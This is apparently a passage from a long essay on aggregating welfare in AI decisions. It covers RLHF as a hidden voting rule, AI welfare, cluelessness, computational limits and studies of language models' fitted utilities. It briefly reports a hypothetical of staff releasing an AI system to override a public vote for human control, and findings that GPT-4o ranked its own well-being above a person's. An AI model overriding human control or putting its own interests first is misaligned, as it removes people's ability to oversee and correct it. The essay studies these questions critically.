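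A human committee that ranked all four populations would face the same contradiction as a machine, and Eckersley extends his warning to bureaucracies that follow rigid rules. Spizzirri objects that a system that leaves some comparisons undecided still has to choose something, and Eckersley admits that waiting, asking a person and choosing at random all have drawbacks.

Some philosophers accept that S is better than P. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a machine while there is so little agreement. He adds that a machine that learns its goals from people is still subject to the theorem if it ends up giving every outcome a single score. Learning from people also brings in an aggregation rule that the designers may not know they have chosen.

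### The hidden vote in human ratings

Companies train language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model then learns to give every answer a score, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula treats all the ratings as if they came from one person whose choices are slightly inconsistent.

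Suppose 51 raters prefer A by 0.1 each, while 49 prefer B by 1.0 each. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 51 per cent of the comparisons and scores 0.04 higher than B (ln(51 ÷ 49)). Training then favours A, although B's total benefit is 49 and A's is only 5.1.

With more than two answers, the hidden rule differs from simple majority voting. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This matches a voting rule in which each voter gives more points to options higher on their list.

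For example, suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B loses to A by three to two but beats C every time, so it wins 70 per cent and comes first. If the company had never included C, which every rater ranks below B, A would have come first. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on a third answer, contrary to Arrow's fourth condition. Raters also have a reason to lie, because A wins if the three who prefer it falsely rank B last.

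Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training the chatbot on their ratings makes it mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, while a few lose information they need to afford college.

A better formula can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters always pick the answer they prefer, no method can reliably determine which answer has the higher average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. If the 49 raters had preferred B by 0.05 instead of 1.0, they would have given the same ratings, but A would have been the better answer. One advantage of ignoring strength of feeling is that a utility monster or a fanatic gets no more influence than anyone else.

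Real raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, and how often they do so can indicate how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a rater is more likely to pick the preferred answer when the difference is large. A number β sets how sharply the choice responds to the difference. If β is 5, raters who prefer A by 0.1 pick it only 62 per cent of the time, while those who prefer B by 1.0 pick it more than 99 per cent of the time. B then wins about 68 per cent of all comparisons, and training favours the answer with the larger total. A would win only if β were above about 39, when its supporters would pick it more than 98 per cent of the time. More careful raters can therefore make the result worse, because their slight preferences become hard to distinguish from strong ones.

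This doesn't always lead to the better answer. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the training method achieves. Suppose that β is still 5 and that about 20 per cent of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average is then about 0.20 and every other answer's is about 0.08. But every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons, so A can't be identified as the better answer from the separate comparisons.

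Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Standard training has a weaker guarantee of about 6.4, which assumes the model can move as far from its starting point as the ratings suggest. Developers normally limit how far it moves. The worst case for standard training then grows exponentially with β, and has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

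An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the 2.5 guarantee with or without the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. These results describe constructed worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller. Still, they give developers a reason to compare aggregation rules before training a model instead of accepting the standard method's default.

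### Who is counted

No aggregation rule can help people whose interests never enter the calculation. If no poorer students rated the college chatbot's answers, it would serve them badly under most rules. A city that surveys only registered patients will miss residents who have given up looking for a doctor. Nearly everyone agrees that these students and residents should count, and the problem is finding them. There is much less agreement about whether AI systems themselves should count.

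Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences that can go well or badly for them. Some developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, says that the company cares about Claude's well-being and wants AI systems to receive care that reflects the truth about their moral status.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, if they can have well-being, could resemble utility monsters. Companies could copy them in moments, run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, and perhaps design them to feel pleasures that humans can't. They might also need less energy than a person. If well-being means getting what one wants, designers could build minds whose only desire is already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing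 the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) objects that their paper doesn't clearly distinguish one being with an enormous claim from many beings with ordinary claims. The distinction matters for the choice of rule, since the product rule left Ana half the resources against one monster but almost nothing against a thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom think ignoring digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but naively giving them whatever resources they could use best could be a disaster for humans. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they suggest a practical compromise in which digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep a share. Because digital minds would produce so much, even a small share might leave humans better off than they are now.

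In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to increase AIs' well-being. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control. A utilitarian who thought this would greatly reduce future AIs' well-being might release a system capable of overriding the vote. Hendrycks wants the government to stop such people from guiding AI development.

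He has better evidence that utilitarian ideas are influential than that they are dangerous. He points to links between senior staff and effective altruism, a movement he describes as close to utilitarianism, but grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He also cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior.

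Commenters in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* reply that a utilitarian can consistently want humans to survive and stay in charge, because AIs may have no well-being or may suffer, and a system that seized power might not care about anyone's welfare. One commenter adds that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality required of them. These replies weaken the claim that utilitarianism favours replacing people with AIs today. It might still do so if the facts about AI well-being turned out a certain way, which is Hendrycks's deeper worry.

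Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which each individual gives more weight to the well-being of those more closely connected to them. An earlier blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects that by the theory's own illustrative figures, you matter about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. Weights like these would be a poor basis for a public decision, even if the figures are only rough, because a city analyst who used them would favour whichever clinic served the analyst's own relatives.

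A planner who wanted to include AIs when adding up people's well-being would struggle to find defensible numbers. Suppose a hospital and a data centre compete for power during a shortage. Keeping the hospital running would give 50,000 patients 1 unit of well-being each, for a total of 50,000. Keeping the data centre running would give 10 million copies of an AI system 0.1 units each, if they have any well-being. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the expected benefit to the AIs is 10 million × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10,000, and the hospital should get the power. At 5 per cent the two sides tie, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell 1 per cent from 5 per cent.

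The company that runs the data centre could also double the AIs' total by starting another 10 million copies. Counting identical copies as a single mind, as Eigenism roughly does, would remove the incentive to make more copies. But as the blog post points out, it would also mean that torturing a million copies of someone is hardly worse than torturing one.

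## Calculating when the options and outcomes cannot all be listed

The choice between the hospital and the data centre had only two options, and the only doubt was whether the AIs could have well-being. In a real shortage, engineers might split the power between the two sites, or cutting off the data centre might disable a service the hospital relies on. Cost-benefit analysts can rank only the options they have listed and count only the outcomes they have thought of.

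### Small and large worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop expected utility theory in the 1950s, thought it applied only to "small worlds", decision problems in which someone can list all the options, states and outcomes in advance. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) quotes his remark that a person is free to "look before he leaps" when the world is small enough. In a large world, some options, states or outcomes are missing from the list, and nobody knows which. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory there, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026).

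Benk and Sokol distinguish three situations that people often group together as uncertainty. The simplest is a known risk, where the decision-maker knows what could happen and how likely each outcome is. The general clinic's 70 per cent chance of full staffing was an example. If the analysts had known the two outcomes but not how likely each was, they would have faced what decision theorists call ambiguity. They could have reduced it by finding out how many similar clinics had filled their posts.

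More research of that kind doesn't help with outcomes that nobody has foreseen, because an analyst can't look up the probability of an event without first thinking of it. For example, a change in visa rules might send half the doctors home, or a railway closure might cut the east off from its hospital. Naming these outcomes puts them on the list, so they can only illustrate the kind of event an analyst might miss.

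A correct answer to a small-world question can still lead to a bad decision. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. A study of how much the hiker should trust the tool's distances would have missed this problem. Benk and Sokol argue that much research on AI advice mistakenly turns open-ended problems into narrow ones with a right answer.

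A single omission can change a decision even when every listed number is correct. Suppose option A scores 10 and option B scores 8, so the machine picks A, but the analysts have missed a 1 per cent chance that A will cause a loss of 500. Including that chance lowers A's expected score to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9, which makes B the better option. Even a 0.4 per cent chance would put B ahead.

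Measuring the 10 and the 8 more precisely would not reveal the mistake. Calculating switching values would not reveal it either, because this tests only the assumptions that officials have already written down. An omission does less harm when it affects every option equally. If B carried the same 1 per cent risk, it would score 2.92 and A would still score higher.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

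Some philosophers think that every decision has enormous gaps of this kind. In 2000 James Lenman used this idea to argue against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine which acts are right. If Lenman is right, consequentialism leaves us clueless about what to do, because we can't foresee most of what follows from our acts. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. This seemed clearly good, but the woman was an ancestor of Hitler.

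Even trivial acts can have large, lasting effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the decision to stop. These effects are likely to matter far more than one safe crossing.

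Greaves rejects the hope that an act's effects fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Officials discount future effects, which reduces their weight in the calculation but not their actual size. At the turbine rule's 3 per cent a year, an effect 200 years away counts for about 1/370 of the same effect today.

Good and bad surprises cancel out only in part. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. The total will typically be about 80 above or below zero. With a million effects it will be about 800 above or below, because the typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. A's lead of 2 over B is tiny by comparison, so the chance that A will turn out better is only slightly above 50 per cent.

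However, a decision-maker who chooses by expected value doesn't have to know which act will turn out better. Greaves points out that a surprise of +80 is as likely as one of −80 and that either act could have produced it. The surprises therefore cancel out on average when the acts are compared, and A's expected lead is still 2.

Lenman objects that this reply depends on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no evidence to favour one over another. The principle can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while listing ten possible colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks this is a problem for some uses of the principle but not for this one. If we have no reason to think that helping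 the old lady will lead to a future tyrant rather than prevent one, it would be arbitrary to give either outcome a 90 per cent chance. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* argues that no special principle is needed. Saving a child has an expected value of one life, and our ignorance of the distant future gives us no reason to change that figure.

The reply fails when we do have reasons that point in different directions. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is a serious problem, especially for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money. Suppose the general clinic would help more children in the east to survive. A larger population might support better schools and transport, or it might put more strain on housing and water. There is evidence on each side, so we can't treat these effects as symmetrical, as we could those of a chance delay. One careful analyst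 might estimate their average at +3 for the clinic, and another at −3. If the clinic leads by only 2 before these effects are counted, the first estimate would keep it ahead and the second would put it behind.

Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of case are different. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies to Lenman that not knowing which acts are best does not refute consequentialism, just as doubts about our senses do not refute the existence of a real world. This reply may save consequentialism as an account of what makes acts right, but it does not help a city choose.

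Humans and non-consequentialists face this problem too, since, as Greaves notes, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. The difficulty is more likely to be hidden when a machine does the calculation, because its output can show one option scoring 2 higher than another without showing that the forecast stopped after ten years.

### Options that nobody listed

Leaving out an option causes a different kind of mistake, because the machine can score every listed option correctly and pick the highest but still miss a better one. Suppose the city could spend £300,000 a year to train 100 of its dialysis patients to treat themselves at home. At the analysts' price of £6,000 per patient, the benefit would be £600,000. The net benefit of £300,000 is more than either clinic offers, but comparing the clinics more carefully would not reveal this option.

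Language models might help here, since they can suggest options as well as score them. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 two-option dilemmas. In 156 of them, based on film plots, the model gave advice. In the other 151, an AI system had to act itself, in settings such as health care and education.

The researchers added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side and set a definite rule for trading them off. The other was a "reframed" option that changed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone whom the original options ignored or by looking at a longer period. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, wrote them for the rest, and the researchers removed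 unsuitable ones.

In the first part of the study, five people and 15 models chose among the four options in each dilemma. People and most models picked the compromise more often than any other option. They rarely picked either extra option in the film dilemmas about safety and security, perhaps because a half-measure is less attractive when someone is in danger.

The models also seemed to favour machine-written options. People picked one of the extra options about as often when other people had written them (60.4 per cent) as when GPT-5 had (62.2 per cent). The models, on average, did so 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain some of the difference, but people's choices hardly varied between the sets, so the dilemmas alone are less likely to explain it. If a city used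 one model to propose options and another to choose among them, the second model might pass over good human suggestions.

The second part compared options written by people with those written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. The percentages are the share of head-to-head comparisons that each writer won:

| Writer | Compromise, overall | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
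| People | 29.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.2% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models did much better overall, but their best ideas were not always the most practical. GPT-5's reframed options easily beat the human ones on general quality but only barely on feasibility, and Qwen's did worse than the human ones on feasibility, although nobody tried out any of the options.

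The test was also easier than noticing a missing option unprompted, because the researchers told the models to write another option and explained which kind they wanted. A model that can do this might still accept a choice between two options without question when an official presents one. The human writers also had no special knowledge of the settings. A kidney nurse would probably think of home dialysis sooner than a graduate student would.

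Asking a model for more options before calculating takes little effort, and analysts can discard the bad ones. They should do so before combining people's interests, because including a bad option can change which option wins under rules such as the Borda count.

### Too many plans to check

A complete list may still be too long to use. Suppose a health department has to make 20 decisions in a row, with ten possible actions each time. That makes 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in about three years, but adding three more decisions would bring the time back to more than 3,000 years.

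Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. It is intractable if the steps grow faster than that, as they do when each extra item doubles the work. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case, however long it runs. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses these categories to survey the problems a moral machine would have to solve.

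Stenseke gives the example of a customer choosing from 30 ingredients at a salad bar. The customer can't judge each ingredient separately, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but horrible together. Finding the best salad therefore means considering 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years at one a second. City projects interact in the same way, since a new bus route makes a distant clinic more useful and a local one less so. A computer checking a billion combinations a second would need 13 days for 50 projects and about 37 years for 60.

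These figures assume that the machine already knows how every combination would turn out. Forecasting adds difficulties of its own, as do other people's reactions. Some of the results that Stenseke collects are:

| Task | Status | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best set of actions | Intractable | Actions change one another's effects |
| Work out exact probabilities in any network of causes | Intractable | Many causes depend on many others |
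| Plan for a fixed period without seeing the whole situation | Intractable | The plan must cover everything the planner might observe |
| Do the same with no end date | Undecidable | There is no limit to how far the plan must reach |
| Find stable rules of behaviour with the largest joint benefit | Intractable | Each person's best action depends on everyone else's |
| Check the consistency of statements in one logic used for reasoning about duties | Undecidable | The logic can express too much |

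The last two rows show that following rules can also require difficult calculation. A rule such as "never steal" is quick to apply, but working out which rules would be best for everyone can be as hard as predicting outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) found evidence of both in a small experiment about whether one character may steal from another. The planning program handled absolute rules easily, but its running time tended to rise as the researchers gave it more moral considerations.

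Most of the "intractable" entries depend on unproven assumptions, chiefly that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some puzzles are hard to solve even though a proposed answer is quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believed this when Stenseke wrote. The undecidable entries don't depend on P ≠ NP.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is right if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best answer to every problem of these kinds. The conclusion matters much less for a machine with a particular job, because the results describe the worst cases. Many real cases are small, like the city's choice between two clinics, or have a structure that makes them easier to compute. With four possible actions, there are only 64 plans even if the order matters, and exact probabilities are easy to calculate when causes form a simple chain. Stenseke also acknowledges that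 learning systems often work far better in practice than theory can explain.

### When an approximate answer is good enough

People can't check 10²⁰ plans either. Stenseke cites research in which people playing strategic games anticipated others' choices only about one and a half steps ahead, on average. Requiring a machine to be perfect before anyone may rely on it would set a standard that no doctor or minister meets.

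*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes how any decision-maker with a fixed amount of time or computing power must look less far ahead if it considers more parties. The paper calls this a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of parties considered plus the number of direct influences between them, and depth is the number of steps ahead that the decision-maker looks. If four groups all affect one another, the breadth is 4 + 12 = 16. With eight such groups it is 8 + 56 = 64, so doubling the number of groups quadruples the breadth.

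Merging groups or shortening the period has moral drawbacks. When analysts merge groups, they have to treat residents who seldom see a doctor the same as residents who need one every month. When they shorten the period, they leave out later effects, as the liver scheme did with its five-year limit. Kanwal and colleagues measure the damage as "regret", the value lost compared with an ideal decision-maker who considers everyone and reasons without limit. This is useful for comparing shortcuts, but it assumes that a correct measure of welfare exists and that the decision-maker knows how the world works. It doesn't cover outcomes that nobody has foreseen.

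An approximation is easier to trust when someone can show how far it might be from the best answer. Suppose the city has £1 million to spend on three projects that don't affect one another:

| Project | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | £600,000 | £900,000 | £1.50 |
| Bus route | £500,000 | £700,000 | £1.40 |
| Screening van | £300,000 | £390,000 | £1.30 |

A quick method is to buy the projects with the best value for money first, then add whatever still fits the budget. This selects the clinic and the van, with a total benefit of £1.29 million. If the city could buy part of a project, the best plan would be the clinic and four-fifths of the bus route, with a benefit of £1.46 million. No plan made up of whole projects can do better, so the quick plan achieves at least 88 per cent of the best possible total. Zilberstein and colleagues made a similar check when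 they compared their heart transplant policy with perfect hindsight.

Such checks aren't always available. Stenseke notes that for causal networks in general, even approximating a probability with guaranteed accuracy is intractable. A guarantee may also be too weak to help. If the best plan would save 100 lives, a method guaranteed to achieve at least half the best result might save only 50. When no guarantee exists, researchers can solve small versions of the problem exactly and compare the shortcut's answers with the exact ones, though the shortcut may do worse on large versions.

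Checking that a plan is worth £1.29 million is also much easier than checking that no better plan exists. A bound of 88 per cent only compares the plan with other plans made from the same list, so it would not change if the clinic carried a risk that nobody had noticed.

### Acting on an incomplete list

One response to unforeseen outcomes is to assume the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent gives a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen level, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

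Suppose the agent assigns 99 per cent probability to a model in which A scores 10 and 1 per cent to one in which A loses 500. B scores 8 in both. If β is 95 per cent, the first model alone is enough, so the agent picks A. If β is 99.5 per cent, it must also include the second model. A's worst result is then −500 and B's is 8, so it picks B. A moderately cautious agent can therefore still choose an option with a small chance of disaster.

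Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause a new kind of event before the mentor does. This solves part of the problem of unforeseen outcomes, because the designers don't have to say in advance which events worry them.

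This pessimistic approach has two drawbacks. First, the proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption very safe by including every model that a computer could in principle run, but then nobody could carry out the calculation. They hope that practical approximations would keep the same benefits. Second, the agent avoids unprecedented events even when they would be good. For example, it would leave the opening of a district's first clinic to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

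A less demanding response is to use rules of thumb. A hospital might require a second doctor's approval for any unusual treatment without trying to predict what could go wrong. Such rules can contain lessons from cases that the person applying them has never seen. Stenseke warns that relying on them is a form of "optimistic conservatism", because a rule that has worked so far may still be worse than one that nobody has tried.

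Leung shows that ignoring some possibilities can be the best policy for someone with a limited memory. In Leung's model, a person repeatedly guesses which of N possible situations is the true one, receives a noisy clue after each guess, and can track evidence using only M memory states. When N is small compared with M, the person does almost as well as someone with unlimited memory. When N is larger, it can be better to ignore some situations completely and concentrate on telling the rest apart. This is a good defence of focusing on a few likely outcomes, but it does not cover analysts who have missed a 1 per cent risk, because the person in the model knows how likely and how important every situation is before deciding which to ignore.

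A third response is to take small, reversible steps. Suppose a trial of option A lowers the score by 1 point but would reveal the danger before any harm, so that the city could switch to B. The expected score is 0.99 × (10 − 1) + 0.01 × (8 − 1) = 8.98, which is higher than 8 for B or 4.9 for A without a trial. For the general clinic, this might mean renting rooms for a year before putting up a building.

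A machine whose list omits the danger would reject the trial, because it would score A at 10 and the trial at 9. Somebody has to add a bonus for reversibility because the list probably has gaps, but nobody can calculate the size of that bonus from the list. Past surprises in similar projects offer some guidance. Trials also work only when harm appears early and people can undo it. A review at the end of the year can't help a patient who died after someone else got the liver.

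### Which limits shrink as AI improves

Unknown probabilities are the easiest limit to reduce, because better models and more data should improve forecasts of how many doctors a clinic will hire. Lists of options should also become more complete, since models already wrote good options in Choi and colleagues' study. People with local knowledge will still have to judge whether those options would work.

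Leung defines a world as small or large only in relation to the person deciding. A problem with 1,000 possible situations may be large for a committee but small for a machine with far more memory, so we shouldn't assume that today's hard problems will always be out of reach. But Leung assumes that the person starts with a complete list of situations. More memory helps with a long list but doesn't add situations that are missing from it.

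More computing power helps less than one might expect with problems that grow exponentially, as the three extra decisions in the health department's plan showed. Better methods can help much more when the problem has a structure they can use, such as when each project affects only its neighbours. No computer can solve every case of an undecidable problem, but one may solve many of the cases people care about.

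AI can help only partly with outcomes that nobody has foreseen. A model that has read thousands of accident reports can suggest dangers that a planning team would miss, and the 1 per cent risk in option A might well be among them. However, neither the model nor the team can tell when the list is complete. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give a formal reason to expect gaps. They describe an agent as a program running inside a larger computation, its world, and prove that the world always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes. Such an agent can't hold a full copy of its surroundings and has to keep learning. This doesn't show that any particular gap will matter, and a machine can choose well between two clinics without a complete model of the world.

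Complex cluelessness may shrink a little as researchers learn more about, say, how population growth affects water supplies. The chance effects of a few seconds' delay will probably stay unpredictable, but they give no reason to prefer one act to another.

Other people's reactions may even become harder to predict. Stenseke describes a result in game theory showing that, in some situations, players can't choose the best responses to their beliefs while also having correct beliefs about one another. If someone sees my decision before they act, it may change the behaviour I was trying to predict. A hospital that learns how a city's program scores proposals can rewrite its bid to score higher, and better AI will help the hospital as well as the city.

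## Testing whether a language model's trade-offs are consistent

A hospital can tailor its bid to a scoring program because the program gives identical bids the same score. A language model might judge the same bids differently depending on the task, favouring the kidney clinic when an official asks for a briefing and the general clinic when the official asks for a press release. Researchers can test for this without deciding which clinic is better, by asking a model about the same trade-off in many ways and checking whether one set of values could explain all the answers.

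### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of this kind on 23 models, all of them now old. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike.
2. They showed a model two outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model could answer only A or B.
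3. They usually asked each question ten times, because a model's answers vary, and then swapped the order of the two outcomes and combined the results.
4. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. A program therefore picked which pairs to try next, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value and had rarely come up.
5. They searched for the utilities that best matched the answers.

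The last step allows for random noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve formula for turning a distance into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If x is 1 higher and both spreads are 1, it is 76 per cent.

The answers were largely consistent. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit them, and the predictions were better for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

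This is good evidence that the answers were not random. But circular preferences are easy to avoid when the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike, and harder to avoid when the options are close. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which tested models on trade-offs specific to AI systems, found that coherent preferences were rare. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work detectably better for outcomes they ranked highly, which is another reason to interpret the fitted numbers cautiously.

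### From utilities to exchange rates

An exchange rate here is the number of lives in one country that a model treats as equal to one life in another. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The natural logarithm, ln N, rises by the same amount every time N doubles. The number a measures how quickly utility rises as more people are saved, and b is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 is zero. The researchers left out any group whose utilities did not fit the curve closely.

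The rate is the ratio of the two numbers of lives that have equal utility. If two countries have the same a, it equals e^(gap in b ÷ a), where e is about 2.718. Small changes in either number therefore have large effects:

| Gap in b | Rate if a = 1 | Rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.15 | 3.2 | 10 |

By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

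A moderate preference can produce a rate of ten, even though that figure sounds like extreme prejudice. Suppose a is 0.5, so that the gap in b is 1.15, and both spreads are 1. The model would then choose to save one Japanese life over one American life about 79 per cent of the time. That would still be unacceptable in an ambulance service, but it is much weaker than a settled willingness to let nine Americans die for one Japanese person.

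The rate may change with the number of lives. If a is 0.5 for the first country and 0.6 for the second, and b is 1 higher for the second, then one life in the second country equals 7.4 in the first, but a hundred lives equal about 1,860, or 18.6 each.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the letters A and B with other labels, and put long software logs in front of the question. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

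A strong correlation across many outcomes can hide a shift large enough to greatly change an exchange rate. The utilities ran from about −3 to 3. If a is 0.5, narrowing the utility gap between two countries by 0.9 cuts the rate from 10 to about 1.7.

A critic reran the published code with a reworded question. The original question compared options such as "600 people in one group are saved" and "500 people in another group are saved". The critic's version also stated who would die under each option, so the first became "600 people in one group are saved and 500 in the other die". With the new wording, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

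The critic suspected that the model had read the original question as asking which news was better rather than whom to save. News that an American has been saved from malaria suggests that malaria is spreading in America, so someone who valued everyone equally might be happier to hear that a Nigerian had been saved.

The paper's lead author replied that the question was always meant to compare the states of the world that such news implies, and that stating who dies changes those states, so the utilities should differ. The author added that the actual question mentioned terminal illness, which is common everywhere, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had made little difference.

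That answers the malaria example well, but it doesn't explain why the rates fell so far once the deaths were made explicit. The author also accepted that the models have no single utility function. The critic's version is the relevant one for a hospital or a city, where helping one group means not helping another.

Other critics doubted that these answers predict what GPT-4o would do if it were advising an army or comparing charities. The lead author replied that hypothetical preferences still matter, since a person who claims to hate people from some country is worrying even if they never act on it. This is a fair reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in those jobs.

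### Allowing a neutral answer

A model that must answer A or B can't answer that the options are tied. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that in close cases a model often gave the same letter even after the options were swapped. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They argue that a model expresses indifference by always picking A, and they found that counting such answers as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate.

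This justifies swapping the order in a test. It is also a concern for anyone using the model, because a city that asked only once about two closely matched clinics might get the one it listed first.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between lives in each pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without it. They averaged the ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the inequality but not the ten-to-one rate.

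They conclude that the test format largely created the apparent bias. Training may instead have taught GPT-4o to declare all lives equal, with a real bias showing only when it couldn't do so. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Their lead author also noted that forced choices are standard in economics and that the fitting method records indifference as a tie. A model that was indifferent between countries should therefore have had a rate of one to one.

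Both results can be correct, and which one matters depends on what the system is used for. An adviser can say it has no preference, but a system dispatching the only available ambulance has to choose. When the choice is between equal numbers of lives, a neutral answer also isn't enough to show that a model values lives equally. A model that does should choose to save two people over one, whichever country the two live in.

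Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers in 24 models. They tested 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, rather than lives. First they asked each model which of two conflicting values should take priority. Then they gave it 3,000 dilemmas and recorded which values its choices served. They compared the rankings from the two methods on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

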